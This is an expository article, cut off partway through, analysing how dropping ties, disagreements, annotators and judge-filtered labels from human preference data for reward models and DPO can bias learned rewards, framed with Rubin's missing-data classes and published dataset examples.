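# Discarded and Regenerated Preference Feedback as a Missing-Data Problem

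## What does it mean to treat discarded feedback as missing data?

Preference feedback is a record of which of two answers a person judged better. Developers of language models collect it because people find it easier to pick the better answer than to write a good one or explain what makes it good. They then train their models to produce answers like the ones people picked. Before training, developers drop ties, comparisons on which annotators disagreed, and labels that another model rates as wrong. They fill some of the gaps with model-generated labels or answers.

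Treating discarded feedback as missing data means asking whether comparisons go missing because of the preferences in them, and how much this distorts what a model learns from the rest. Statisticians have studied how missing data affect estimates since the 1970s. The central question in their theory is whether the chance that a record is missing depends on what it would have shown.

### From comparisons to rewards

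A preference comparison is a judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgments. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer, and the dataset stores that preference as a label.

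The label is often coarser than the judgment behind it. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on training from human feedback, describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales with no tie option. Developers have reduced even eight-point responses to binary labels before training. Lambert also expects buyers to discard a larger share of a vendor's early batches than of later ones because of poor quality. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, so outsiders can rarely inspect the discarded data.

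To turn labels into something a model can optimise, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the gap between their rewards. Equal rewards split the votes evenly, a gap of 1 gives the better answer 73% of the votes, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding a constant to every answer's reward doesn't change these shares, so comparisons can reveal only the gaps between rewards.

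Nobody observes the rewards, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. They typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single score, and adjust the parameters to make the dataset's labels as probable as possible under the formula above. If the score is a weighted sum of the answer's features, this is logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features, as Liu and colleagues point out. Decades of results about logistic regression with missing records can therefore be used here. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

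Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised training objective has an exact solution. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\pi$ the best model under the objective and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, then

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

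The last term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. This leaves the Bradley–Terry formula with the language model's own probabilities in place of the scores, and DPO fits it to the labels with the same logistic loss. Therefore, neither method uses comparisons that a filter has removed.

Three variables describe the filtering. $X$ is the prompt and the two answers. $Y$ is 1 if the person prefers a designated answer (the longer one, say) and 0 otherwise. $R$ is 1 if the comparison is kept for training and 0 if it is discarded. The reward model estimates $P(Y \mid X)$ from the comparisons with $R = 1$.

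### Rubin's conditions

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing. His central condition is called "missing at random", a misleading name because the gaps need not be haphazard. As Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) restate it in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, the probability of the pattern of gaps, given the observed data, must not vary with the missing values. That probability may still depend on the observed data, however strongly.

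When only $Y$ can go missing, the standard classification has three cases. Discards are missing completely at random (MCAR) if $P(R=1 \mid X, Y)$ is the same for every comparison, as when a team trains on a random half of its data to save computing time. They are missing at random (MAR) if the probability depends on $X$ but, given $X$, not on $Y$, as when a rule drops every comparison with an answer over 2,000 words, whichever answer won. They are missing not at random (MNAR) if the probability still depends on $Y$ given $X$, as when a filter deletes human labels that contradict a judge model. A judge model is a language model or reward model that a developer uses to label or filter comparisons.

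Seaman and colleagues note that Rubin's 1976 paper did not use the term MCAR and paired "missing at random" (MAR) with a further condition, that the observed data be "observed at random". They also found two readings of MAR in use. Rubin's own covers only the pattern of missing data that actually occurred, while most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. Since developers run the same filter over many batches, the stricter reading is the natural one for feedback.

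Missingness is ignorable if the analyst gets the same answer with or without a model of it. A few lines of algebra show when that is so. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the reward model and $\varphi$ those of the filter. A retained comparison contributes $P_\theta(Y \mid X)\,P_\varphi(R=1 \mid X,Y)$ to the likelihood, the function that the fit maximises. For a discard the label is unknown, so its contribution is a sum over both possibilities:

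$$\sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} P_\theta(y \mid X)\,P_\varphi(R=0 \mid X,y).$$

Under MAR, the filter's factor does not depend on $y$, so it moves outside the sum. The two preference probabilities left inside add up to 1 and $\theta$ disappears, so the discard carries no information about the reward and it is correct to leave it out. Under MNAR, the factor stays inside the sum and the discard does carry information about $\theta$, so fitting only the retained labels maximises the wrong function.

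Rubin also required the two sets of parameters to be "distinct", so that knowing one would not narrow down the other. Annotators who skip a comparison whenever its reward gap is small would violate this requirement, because the reward then governs the skipping. The violation is fairly benign, since skipping still depends on $X$ alone and ignoring the skips therefore does not bias the estimate. It does waste evidence, because each skip indicates a small gap.

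### Selection on X and selection on Y

The distinction that matters most for filtered feedback comes straight out of Bayes' rule. Among the retained comparisons,

$$P(Y=1 \mid X, R=1) = P(Y=1 \mid X)\,\frac{P(R=1 \mid X, Y=1)}{P(R=1 \mid X)}.$$

If retention depends only on $X$, the fraction equals 1 and the preference probabilities don't change. For example, a filter might remove nine in ten comparisons about programming and none about cooking. This greatly changes the mix of cases, but among the remaining programming comparisons, the same share of people prefer each answer as before, apart from sampling error.

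If retention depends on $Y$ given $X$, the preference probabilities themselves change. Taking log-odds makes the size of the change plain:

$$\text{log-odds}(Y=1 \mid X, R=1) = \text{log-odds}(Y=1 \mid X) + \log \frac{P(R=1 \mid X, Y=1)}{P(R=1 \mid X, Y=0)}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that one answer beats another equal the reward gap between them, so the learned gap equals the true gap plus the logarithm of the ratio of the retention rates for wins and losses. A filter that retains one answer's wins twice as often as its losses adds about 0.69 to that answer's lead, so two answers that people like equally would appear to split 67 to 33. Collecting more data through the same filter does not shrink the added term, because it does not depend on sample size.

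A result from epidemiology seems to offer a solution. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression* (Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter, 2015) shows that when missingness depends only on the outcome, logistic regression on the complete records biases the intercept but not the covariate coefficients. Case-control studies rely on this when they recruit patients and healthy people at different rates. The result is specific to logistic regression; a table in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* lists linear regression as generally biased under the same conditions.

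Reward models seldom benefit, because real filters respond to content and not to the outcome alone. Suppose the interface shows the two answers in random order and $Y$ records whether the answer on the left won. Selection on $Y$ alone would favour left-hand wins regardless of content, but a filter that favours wins by longer answers depends on both $Y$ and which side the longer answer was on. Bartlett and colleagues find that such joint dependence generally biases the coefficients, unless the retention probability splits into a factor for $X$ and a factor for $Y$, which it does not here. An analyst could make the filter depend on $Y$ alone by recoding $Y$ as "the longer answer won". But the intercept would then be the average advantage of longer answers, which is part of what the reward model is supposed to learn, so the recoding would only move the error to another coefficient.

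A subtler problem arises when the filter uses information that the reward model does not. Suppose a developer drops all labels from annotators with a poor record. Because that record is on file, the discards may well be MAR given $X$ and the record. But the reward model conditions only on $X$, so if the excluded annotators tend to prefer different answers, $P(Y \mid X)$ still shifts among the retained labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the shift can be large. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These figures come from ratings rather than paired comparisons, but the mechanism is the same. Fitting to what is left does not correct the shift, but an analyst who still has the annotator records for the discards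 can reweight the retained labels to compensate.

Selection on $X$ is safe only if the model can represent the preferences correctly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training finds the reward function whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to the real ones, with each pair of answers weighted by how often it appears in the data. Filtering on $X$ alone changes only these weights. If some available reward function matches every pair, the weights don't matter, at least for pairs that appear in the data. If none does, the fit is a compromise, and the pairs it gets wrong depend on the weights.

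*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example. Answers A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and people's labels follow Bradley–Terry exactly. The language model has one adjustable parameter, and near its starting point it can express only rewards of the form $(\alpha, -\alpha, 0)$, so raising A's reward lowers B's by the same amount. If comparisons of A with C dominate the data, DPO makes $\alpha$ positive to fit them, and the trained model favours A over B, even though B is better and no labels were corrupted.

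Filtering can change the sign of $\alpha$ in the same example. With the three pairs equally common, $\alpha$ is about −0.43 and B ranks first. Discarding three quarters of the comparisons that involve B, regardless of the winner, makes $\alpha$ positive. This is easy to arrange in a one-parameter model, and the example doesn't show how large the effect is in a model with billions of parameters. Bartlett and colleagues expect a mildly wrong model to suffer only small biases of this kind, and consider the estimates from a severely wrong one questionable even with complete data.

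### Deleted, never given, replaced

How a label went missing affects what anyone can do about it. In the easiest case, an annotator gave the label and a filter then deleted it. If the developer kept a log, the label is missing only to people downstream of the filter, and the developer can check whether the deletions depended on $Y$.

Other labels never existed because the annotator skipped the comparison, ran out of time or ignored the request. *Active learning with biased non-response to label requests* (2023) applies Rubin's classification to this situation. Here $Y$ is what the person would have chosen, which no log contains. Researchers can still collect a new label, but always later and often from someone else.

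Sometimes a model or a rule replaces the discarded label $Y$ with a substitute, $\tilde Y$, so the dataset has no visible gap. Lambert reports that many teams new to the field skip human data and rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Unless someone marked the substitutes, an analyst will take them for human preferences. The result then depends on which comparisons the filter removed and on how $\tilde Y$ relates to $Y$ among them. Replacement is a form of imputation, the filling in of missing values. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, stress that good imputation is not the same as accurate prediction. It has to preserve how the variables vary together and how uncertain the missing values are, and always guessing the likelier answer does neither.

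### Whose preference is missing?

Bias is the difference between an estimate and its target, so measuring the bias from discarded feedback requires defining the "true preference." Part of that is deciding whose preference to estimate. Liu and colleagues list several possible targets: an average over everyone, the preference of a subgroup, a separate preference for each person, and an aggregate designed to be robust. A filter can distort one of these without distorting another.

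Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, also model the probability of a preference as depending on the annotator's state, such as fatigue or distress. In their model, the dataset reflects an average over the states annotators were in while they worked. They offer this as a hypothesis and have not measured an effect. There is stronger evidence that people don't hold firmly to the choices they report. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then, on 200 occasions, showed them the answer they had rejected as though they had picked it. In 91% of cases they did not object. This makes it hard to treat a single click as a measure of a fixed preference, but it doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary. Some participants went on to justify the answer they had really chosen, even though it was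 no longer on the screen.

Ghafouri and colleagues go further and argue that some labels don't reflect a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on. Annotators may also read the question differently, with "helpful" meaning informative to one and emotionally supportive to another. If an annotator had no preference, discarding their label doesn't leave a preference missing from the data. Filtering out careless annotators can therefore bias the data for someone who wants to know what the whole pool would have clicked, but correct it for someone who wants only settled opinions.

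The most workable target for studying filters is the label that the original pool of annotators would have recorded, under the original instructions, for every comparison, including the discarded ones. Researchers can check this target by going back to a sample of comparisons. However, the labels would reflect every fault of the pool and the instructions. No treatment of missing data can close the further gap between these labels and what users would want on reflection.

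### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people each compare a longer answer with a shorter but otherwise similar one. Let $Y = 1$ mean that the person prefers the longer answer, and assume that every label records the person's preference accurately. 600 people prefer the longer answer and 400 prefer the shorter. A judge model that favors longer answers then filters the labels, keeping 95% of those for the longer answer and 40% of those for the shorter.

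| Preference | Collected | Retention rate | Retained | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer ($Y=1$) | 600 | 95% | 570 | 30 |
| Shorter answer ($Y=0$) | 400 | 40% | 160 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | 73% | 730 | 270 |

All the comparisons are of the same type, so $X$ cannot account for the difference between the two retention rates. This is selection on $Y$, so the discards are MNAR and the retained labels overrepresent the longer answer. The developer has the whole table and can see the 95% and 40% retention rates. Someone who downloads the filtered dataset gets 570 labels for the longer answer and 160 for the shorter, and perhaps a note that 270 comparisons failed a quality check.

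## Which feedback is discarded, and does that depend on the preference that was lost?

The retention rates in that example, 95% and 40%, are invented. Developers rarely publish real ones, but several have described their rules for dropping comparisons, and the rule alone is often enough to tell whether the discards are MCAR, MAR or MNAR. For anyone who cannot see the deleted labels, the discards are MNAR if a comparison with the same prompt and answers would have had a different chance of staying in the data had the person preferred the other answer.

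Hardly any documented exclusion is MCAR. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset of rated answer pairs from NVIDIA. The researchers held back 5% of it for validation, and this exclusion is MCAR if they drew it at random. Some of their other exclusions were MAR. Before any preferences existed, they removed prompts that were not in English and prompts that contained code, because their annotators could not be expected to judge them.

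A content filter can do damage even when the data it removes are MAR. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a rare account of this. Earlier versions of Llama 3 scored coding examples for correctness and style, and the developers kept only those with full marks on both. Benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of difficult prompts. The developers then revised answers to some of the hardest prompts until the answers passed. The examples were for the model to imitate, not comparisons, so no preferences were lost, and the damage came from the change in the mix of prompts.

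### Weak preferences and ties

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how Anthropic collected an early set of comparisons. Workers chatted with a model, picked one of two answers at each turn and could mark how strongly they preferred it. The team kept a comparison only if the worker had marked a preference stronger than the weakest option, then weighted all the remaining comparisons equally, regardless of strength. The conversation continued from the answer the worker had picked, so even a dropped comparison shaped later prompts.

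Other developers had similar rules. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the public documentation of six model families, found that OpenAI encouraged its InstructGPT annotators to mark ties, then dropped the ties when it turned their rankings into pairs. Meta asked Llama 3's annotators to choose among four strengths of preference and trained only on the top two, "significantly better" and "better". A year earlier, for Llama 2, Meta had used a similar scale to set the reward gap required in training, with wider gaps for stronger preferences.

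Neither Anthropic nor Meta says, where it describes its rule, how many comparisons the rule removed. A later NVIDIA dataset allows a rough estimate. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no score of 0. NVIDIA averaged the three scores closest to one another and rounded the result, which was 0 for 22% of pairs, a slight preference for 33% and a stronger one for the remaining 45%. NVIDIA dropped only the pairs that rounded to 0. Meta's rule would also have discarded the slight preferences, and so more than half of the dataset, although the two scales differ and Meta's pairs may have been easier to tell apart.

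Discarded ties are MNAR if a tie counts as one of the possible outcomes, because the outcome alone decides whether the comparison stays. The strength of a preference depends largely on how far apart the two answers are. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 93.4% of strong preferences came with a difference of 3 or 4 points in the answers' helpfulness ratings, though the same annotators gave both the preferences and the ratings. To the extent that strength depends on the gap between the answers, dropping weak preferences is selection on $X$. But people who compare the same two answers also differ in how strongly they feel. Those who side with the less popular answer are likely to find the choice closer, so dropping weak preferences removes a larger share of their votes. This makes these discards MNAR and exaggerates the popular answer's lead.

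The published figures show a small difference of this sort by position on the screen. The second answer won 41.6% of pairs, including 18.5 points from slight preferences. The first won 36.5%, including 14.8 points from slight preferences. Dropping slight preferences would therefore keep 56% of the second answer's wins and 59% of the first's. This doesn't prove that retention depends on $Y$ given $X$, because stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Selection on the outcome can also remove an error as well as add one. If people favoured the second answer only because they read it last, the rule would slightly reduce that bias.

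Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, again excluded pairs with an average score of 0 from reward-model training, but they published them. Scores in the general, science and coding parts of the dataset cluster around −2 and 2, whereas scores in the multilingual part peak at 0, so the rule removes a larger share of the multilingual data. The team suggests two possible explanations. A different company managed the annotators for the other three parts and may have trained them to give stronger judgments, or the multilingual prompts were easier, so the models' answers differed less. If the first explanation is right, whether a comparison is used to train the reward model depends partly on which contractor handled it. As of 2026, Lambert names the HelpSteer series as the largest recent human preference data released for models, so its rules are the best public guide to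 current practice, though the leading companies may do something else.

### The best and worst of many answers

Some developers sample several answers to each prompt, score them with a judge model and train on two of them. According to Chalkidis, Alibaba's report on Qwen2 describes a reward model that picks the most and least preferred answers as a pair for DPO. *IPO* (2025) does the same with four answers, scoring each by the language model's own probability of replying "Yes". It keeps one of the six possible pairs.

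*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) samples 200 answers per prompt, which make 19,900 possible pairs, and repeats some tests with 400. It builds training pairs from answers at chosen points of the score distribution, from the minimum to the maximum. Answers three or four standard deviations above the mean worked about as well as the highest-scoring answer, and answers equally far below the mean worked about as well as the lowest-scoring one. But pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one gave worse results as the number of samples grew, and rejecting an answer two standard deviations below the mean worked better.

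These discards are missing at random (MAR). The judge model computes its scores from the text, so once the text is known, which pair is kept doesn't depend on which response a person would have preferred. But no person labeled the retained pairs either; the judge model's ordering supplies their labels. Reweighting those pairs therefore gives a better estimate of how the judge model ranks responses, but it doesn't estimate human preferences.

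Discards can depend on the lost preference when a model's scores decide which *human* labels to keep. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes fDPO, a method that drops a comparison if the model in training can write an answer that scores higher than the one the human preferred. Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 3 and answer B a score of 1, and the model's own new answer scores 2. fDPO keeps the comparison if the person preferred A and drops it if they preferred B. The prompt and the answers are the same in both cases, so the discards are MNAR. When the new answer's score falls between the other two, the rule deletes exactly the labels that contradict the reward model.

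### Comparisons without consensus

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, built a benchmark that tests reward models on text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Annotators first wrote criteria for judging each pair of answers. For each criterion, three annotators then each chose the better answer or called a tie. The team removed 38% of the samples and kept 3,725. The criteria were too vague or too specific in 23% of the original samples, and the annotators reached no consensus on another 15%.

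The first cut depended on the wording of the criterion, which is part of $X$ here, so those discards are MAR. The second depended on the labels, so it is MNAR. Jin and colleagues did keep the ties that annotators agreed on, and these are hard for models. Their own reward model scored 73.7% without ties and 65.4% with them. The missing 15% can't bias a reward model directly, because this is a benchmark and not training data, but without it a model's score is weak evidence of how the model handles contested comparisons. The three annotators were all computer science PhD students, and a more varied group might have disagreed more often.

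HelpSteer2-Preference combines two rules about disagreement. The team first dropped the 10% of pairs whose three closest scores spanned more than two points, then dropped the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to 0. Together the rules removed about 30% of pairs.

The second rule removes pairs whose average score is near 0. No annotator could give a score of 0, so such an average means that annotators picked different winners. Scores on opposite sides of 0 that lie within two points of each other can only be −1 and 1, which always average roughly 0. Together, the two rules therefore keep only pairs on which all three retained annotators picked the same winner.

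Keeping only unanimous comparisons makes the discards MNAR, even though the rule treats both answers the same. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B and three of them vote independently. The vote is unanimous 44% of the time when A wins the majority, but only 13% of the time when B does. A therefore wins 93% of the retained comparisons, although only 70% of people prefer it.

Wang and colleagues report that agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), rose from 0.49 to 0.84 after the first rule and the trimming of outlying scores, and to 0.88 after the second. They take this as a sign of reliable data, but deleting disagreements raises agreement whether the deleted votes were careless or sincere, so we can't infer from the increase which they were. The earlier HelpSteer2 report, which used a similar cut-off, acknowledges that annotators may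 differ because of individual preferences and not only because they misunderstood the task.

### Why annotators disagree

Removing disagreement between annotators would do little harm if most of it came from carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first appeared in 2024) tested whether it does, using two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators. The version of HelpSteer2 used in the study has about 12,000 pairs, each rated by three to five annotators.

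A pair counts as "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless everyone marked a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators significantly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the categories consistently. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

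| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
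| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and broken output | 14% | 24% |

One prompt in MultiPref is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists considerations in 356 words, and the other is a 53-word reply that it depends on the person. Preferring either answer doesn't look like a mistake. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than annotator error.

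The evidence is better for the first half of that conclusion than for the second. The coders inferred causes by reading the pairs, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of about 0.59). A difference in length shows that annotators had something to disagree about, but not that each of them holds a settled view about length. A more direct test would be to ask the same people again some weeks later, because choices that reflect taste should mostly repeat and careless ones should not.

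For a filter that removes disagreements, however, the first half is enough to cause concern. The discards contain more pairs that differ in length and format, more ambiguous requests and, in MultiPref, more refusals, so they are not a random sample of topics or answers. A developer who drops them loses evidence specifically where people want different things.

Keeping contested pairs in the training data does not preserve the disagreement if the labels record only the majority's choice. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on majority labels from MultiPref. It gave its favoured answer an average probability of 79% on pairs where annotators agreed, and 66% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 67% and 58%. Under both methods, the reward models treated diverging pairs much like pairs with high agreement.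 A model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer, instead of a single number, was better at telling diverging pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Later work suggests that taste and noise aren't the only explanations for disagreement. The HelpSteer3-Preference results suggest that a contractor's training may affect how often annotators commit to an answer. The PhD students who labelled Omni-Reward had a written criterion for every judgment and still failed to agree on 15% of samples, so clearer instructions don't remove all disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues argued in 2026 that some annotators have no preference to report. A filter that acts only on the amount of disagreement can't separate these cases, but a developer would want to keep differences of taste, correct for the contractor's influence and delete the answers of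 people who had no view.

### Removed annotators

Some rules exclude annotators rather than individual comparisons. The company that managed annotation for HelpSteer2 deleted the work of annotators whom it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. Wang and colleagues don't give a separate figure for this, but they report that filtering at all stages excluded about half of all annotations, the highest overall rate in any of these accounts. Counting only the 10% of samples dropped at the end would greatly understate the loss.

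If a contractor removes annotators for failing a reading test, the discards are MAR given the test results. If it removes them for low agreement, the labels themselves determine who is removed. Someone with unusual but sincere tastes will agree with few colleagues and may lose every label, including those on which everyone agreed. These discards are MNAR given only the prompt and answers, but close to MAR given the annotator's full record, because a single label barely affects the decision. One label shifts the agreement rate by at most 0.2 percentage points for someone with 500 labels, but it can shift the rate by 10 points for someone with ten, and the approximation then fails.

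Bai and colleagues selected workers mainly for sophisticated and varied writing rather than agreement, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. They chose from about 20 people who had produced some 80% of the data, and banned a small number of others for very poor work. Selecting for writing depends on $Y$ only if people who write well prefer different answers from people who don't, which seems plausible but would be harder to detect. The labels were noisier as a result, and workers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time.

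Selection can also happen before the preference data is collected. Chalkidis notes that OpenAI screened InstructGPT's annotators partly by how well their rankings matched its own. This screening leaves no gaps in the data from the annotators OpenAI hired, but as a sample of the public, the data lacks the people whose preferences differed most from the developers'.

Biased feedback can also pass an agreement check. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that annotators who share a bias, for example because they work under the same conditions, will agree with one another.

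### Skipped comparisons and silent users

The HelpSteer2 guidelines required annotators to skip any sample that contained personal information, such as a name or a phone number. These skips depend on the text, so the gaps are MAR. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators also skipped tasks they could not rate effectively, and whether those gaps are MAR depends on why they couldn't. If nobody could have followed a passage of specialist mathematics, the skip depends on $X$. But suppose only people with a mathematical background answer, and they prefer terse proofs while others would have preferred a longer explanation. The skips then depend on the missing preference, so they are MNAR unless the dataset records each annotator's background.

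HelpSteer2-Preference annotators could also mark "neither response is valid" instead of choosing a winner. Excluding these annotations and skips left fewer than 10% of samples with under three usable annotations. An annotator who finds both answers worthless has arguably expressed no preference between them, so there is no label to recover. HelpSteer3-Preference removes the whole sample if even one annotator chooses this option, which also discards the other annotators' preferences. Exclusion therefore depends on the number of annotators. If each has a 5% chance of rejecting both answers, independently of the rest, a sample with three annotators has a 14% chance of removal and a sample with five has a 23% chance.

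The largest gap may be outside annotation projects, in chat applications. These show users thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or two answers to choose from, and many conversations end without a click. Lambert describes these interfaces but doesn't say how often people respond. The missing clicks would be MAR if, say, people on phones clicked less often, preferred the same answers as everyone else and left a record of their device. It seems more likely that people click when an answer annoys or delights them. If so, whether they respond depends on what they would have said, and the missing clicks are MNAR.

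*Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) notes that popular products and films appear in more comparisons, so an analyst who ignores exposure will mistake it for preference. Its correction assumes that exposure or availability largely determines which comparisons get recorded. This is a form of MAR, which is reasonable when a shop seldom stocks a product but harder to defend when a person saw both answers and chose not to comment.

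Developers who do use clicks also filter them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a probabilistic model of how users compare answers, uses it to infer how attentive each user was, and selects training data accordingly. Such a model could score a sincere user with rare tastes as inattentive. The retained clicks would then have been selected twice, by the user and by the developer, and both selections may depend on the preference.

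### Who is looking

Whether an exclusion rule is MAR or MNAR depends on what data the analyst can see. For a curator who kept a copy of the deleted labels, exclusion depends only on recorded data, so the rule is MAR, or more simply, no data is missing. The same rule is MNAR for someone who downloads the filtered file.

Diverging Preferences shows how much difference access to individual annotations makes. The public release of HelpSteer2 contained about 10,000 samples, excluded those on which annotators disagreed most, and gave only the aggregated rating for each answer. Nobody could have worked out from it that 24% of pairs diverged. Zhang and colleagues could because the dataset's creators, three of whom co-wrote the study, supplied the individual annotations, including those for the excluded samples. The researchers then released the annotations, so anyone can now analyse them.

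The table compares the two positions. A "curator" holds every record that ever existed, and a "downloader" has only the retained comparisons and a description of the rule.

| Rule | Published rate | Curator | Downloader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random validation split | 5% (HelpSteer2) | MCAR | MCAR |
| Unsuitable language or topic | Not given | MAR | MAR |
| Average preference of 0 | 22% (HelpSteer2-Preference) | MAR | MNAR |
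| All but the best and worst answers | 5 of 6 pairs (*IPO*) | MAR, but with no human labels | MAR, but with no human labels |
| Vague or over-specific criterion | 23% (Omni-Reward) | MAR | MAR |
| No consensus | 15% (Omni-Reward); 10% (HelpSteer2-Preference) | MAR | MNAR |
| Annotators with low agreement | Part of about 50% (HelpSteer2) | MAR | MNAR |
| Skipped as too hard to judge | Part of under 10% (HelpSteer2-Preference) | Possibly MNAR | Possibly MNAR |
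| Users who never click | Unknown | Probably MNAR | Probably MNAR |

Curating the dataset helps a developer little when users never gave a label. The developer may know which users gave no feedback and what they were reading, which can make the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption more plausible, but it has no deleted labels to examine.

When labels are missing at random (MAR), a downloader can do less to correct for the loss than the curator can. If a developer deletes whole rows, the prompts and answers are lost along with the labels, so the downloader can't restore the original mix or even tell which kinds of prompt are gone. Publishing the text of the discarded rows without their labels would solve that problem, but it wouldn't resolve the cases where labels are missing not at random (MNAR).

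### What a dataset would have to record

Chalkidis searched the documentation of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen for answers to ten questions, including whether the developer filtered its human preference data. He found no answer to that question for Gemini, Gemma or Qwen. The details for GPT and Claude come from 2022, and later documents add nothing. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes several cleaning steps, but he could not establish whether they applied to preference data or only to examples for the model to imitate. He calls filtering "very under-specified" and finds that developers have disclosed less about alignment data as a whole since the early reports, or stopped disclosing it. Some recent documents don't make clear whether the developer used human preferences at all.

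*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) warns that unobserved confounding, where a hidden factor influences both the data and the outcome, is especially troublesome when annotations are missing not at random. It suggests using explicit missing-data models and sensitivity analysis, but both need a description of what is missing, which few datasets provide.

Three fields would let a reader classify most exclusions. The first is the reason for discarding each comparison. A note that 270 comparisons "failed a quality check" doesn't distinguish "average of 0" from "contained a phone number", which belong to different classes. The second is the original label, with its strength and every annotator's vote instead of the average, so that the reader can see what the curator saw. The third is a pseudonymous identifier for the annotator, without which nobody can tell whether a filter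 removed scattered mistakes or one group's preferences. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably include annotator identifiers, and they usually lack logs of how tasks were assigned.

If a filter uses a judge model, each record also needs the model's version and its score for each answer. Readers can then check whether the filter discarded human labels more often when they contradicted the judge. Replacement labels need to be marked as replacements.

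Privacy limits what a developer can publish, most obviously when a row was excluded because it contained personal information. In that case, the developer can publish the row's reason code without its text. Skips and silent users leave no label to preserve, so the developer would have to log each time someone saw two answers and could have chosen between them, whether or not they did. Without that total, readers can't calculate the response rate from the number of clicks.

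## What does dropping ties and hard comparisons do to the learned reward?

Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA have all dropped ties or weak preferences before training a reward model. Whether this distorts the learned reward depends on why people call a tie, for which statisticians proposed two classical accounts, in 1967 and 1970. Dropping ties exaggerates every difference in reward between two answers under the 1967 account, but does not bias the reward under the 1970 account.

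### Two models of a tie

Both accounts add a third outcome to the Bradley–Terry model. Write $d$ for the reward gap $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. In Davidson's model of 1970, a parameter $\nu \geq 0$ sets how common ties are:

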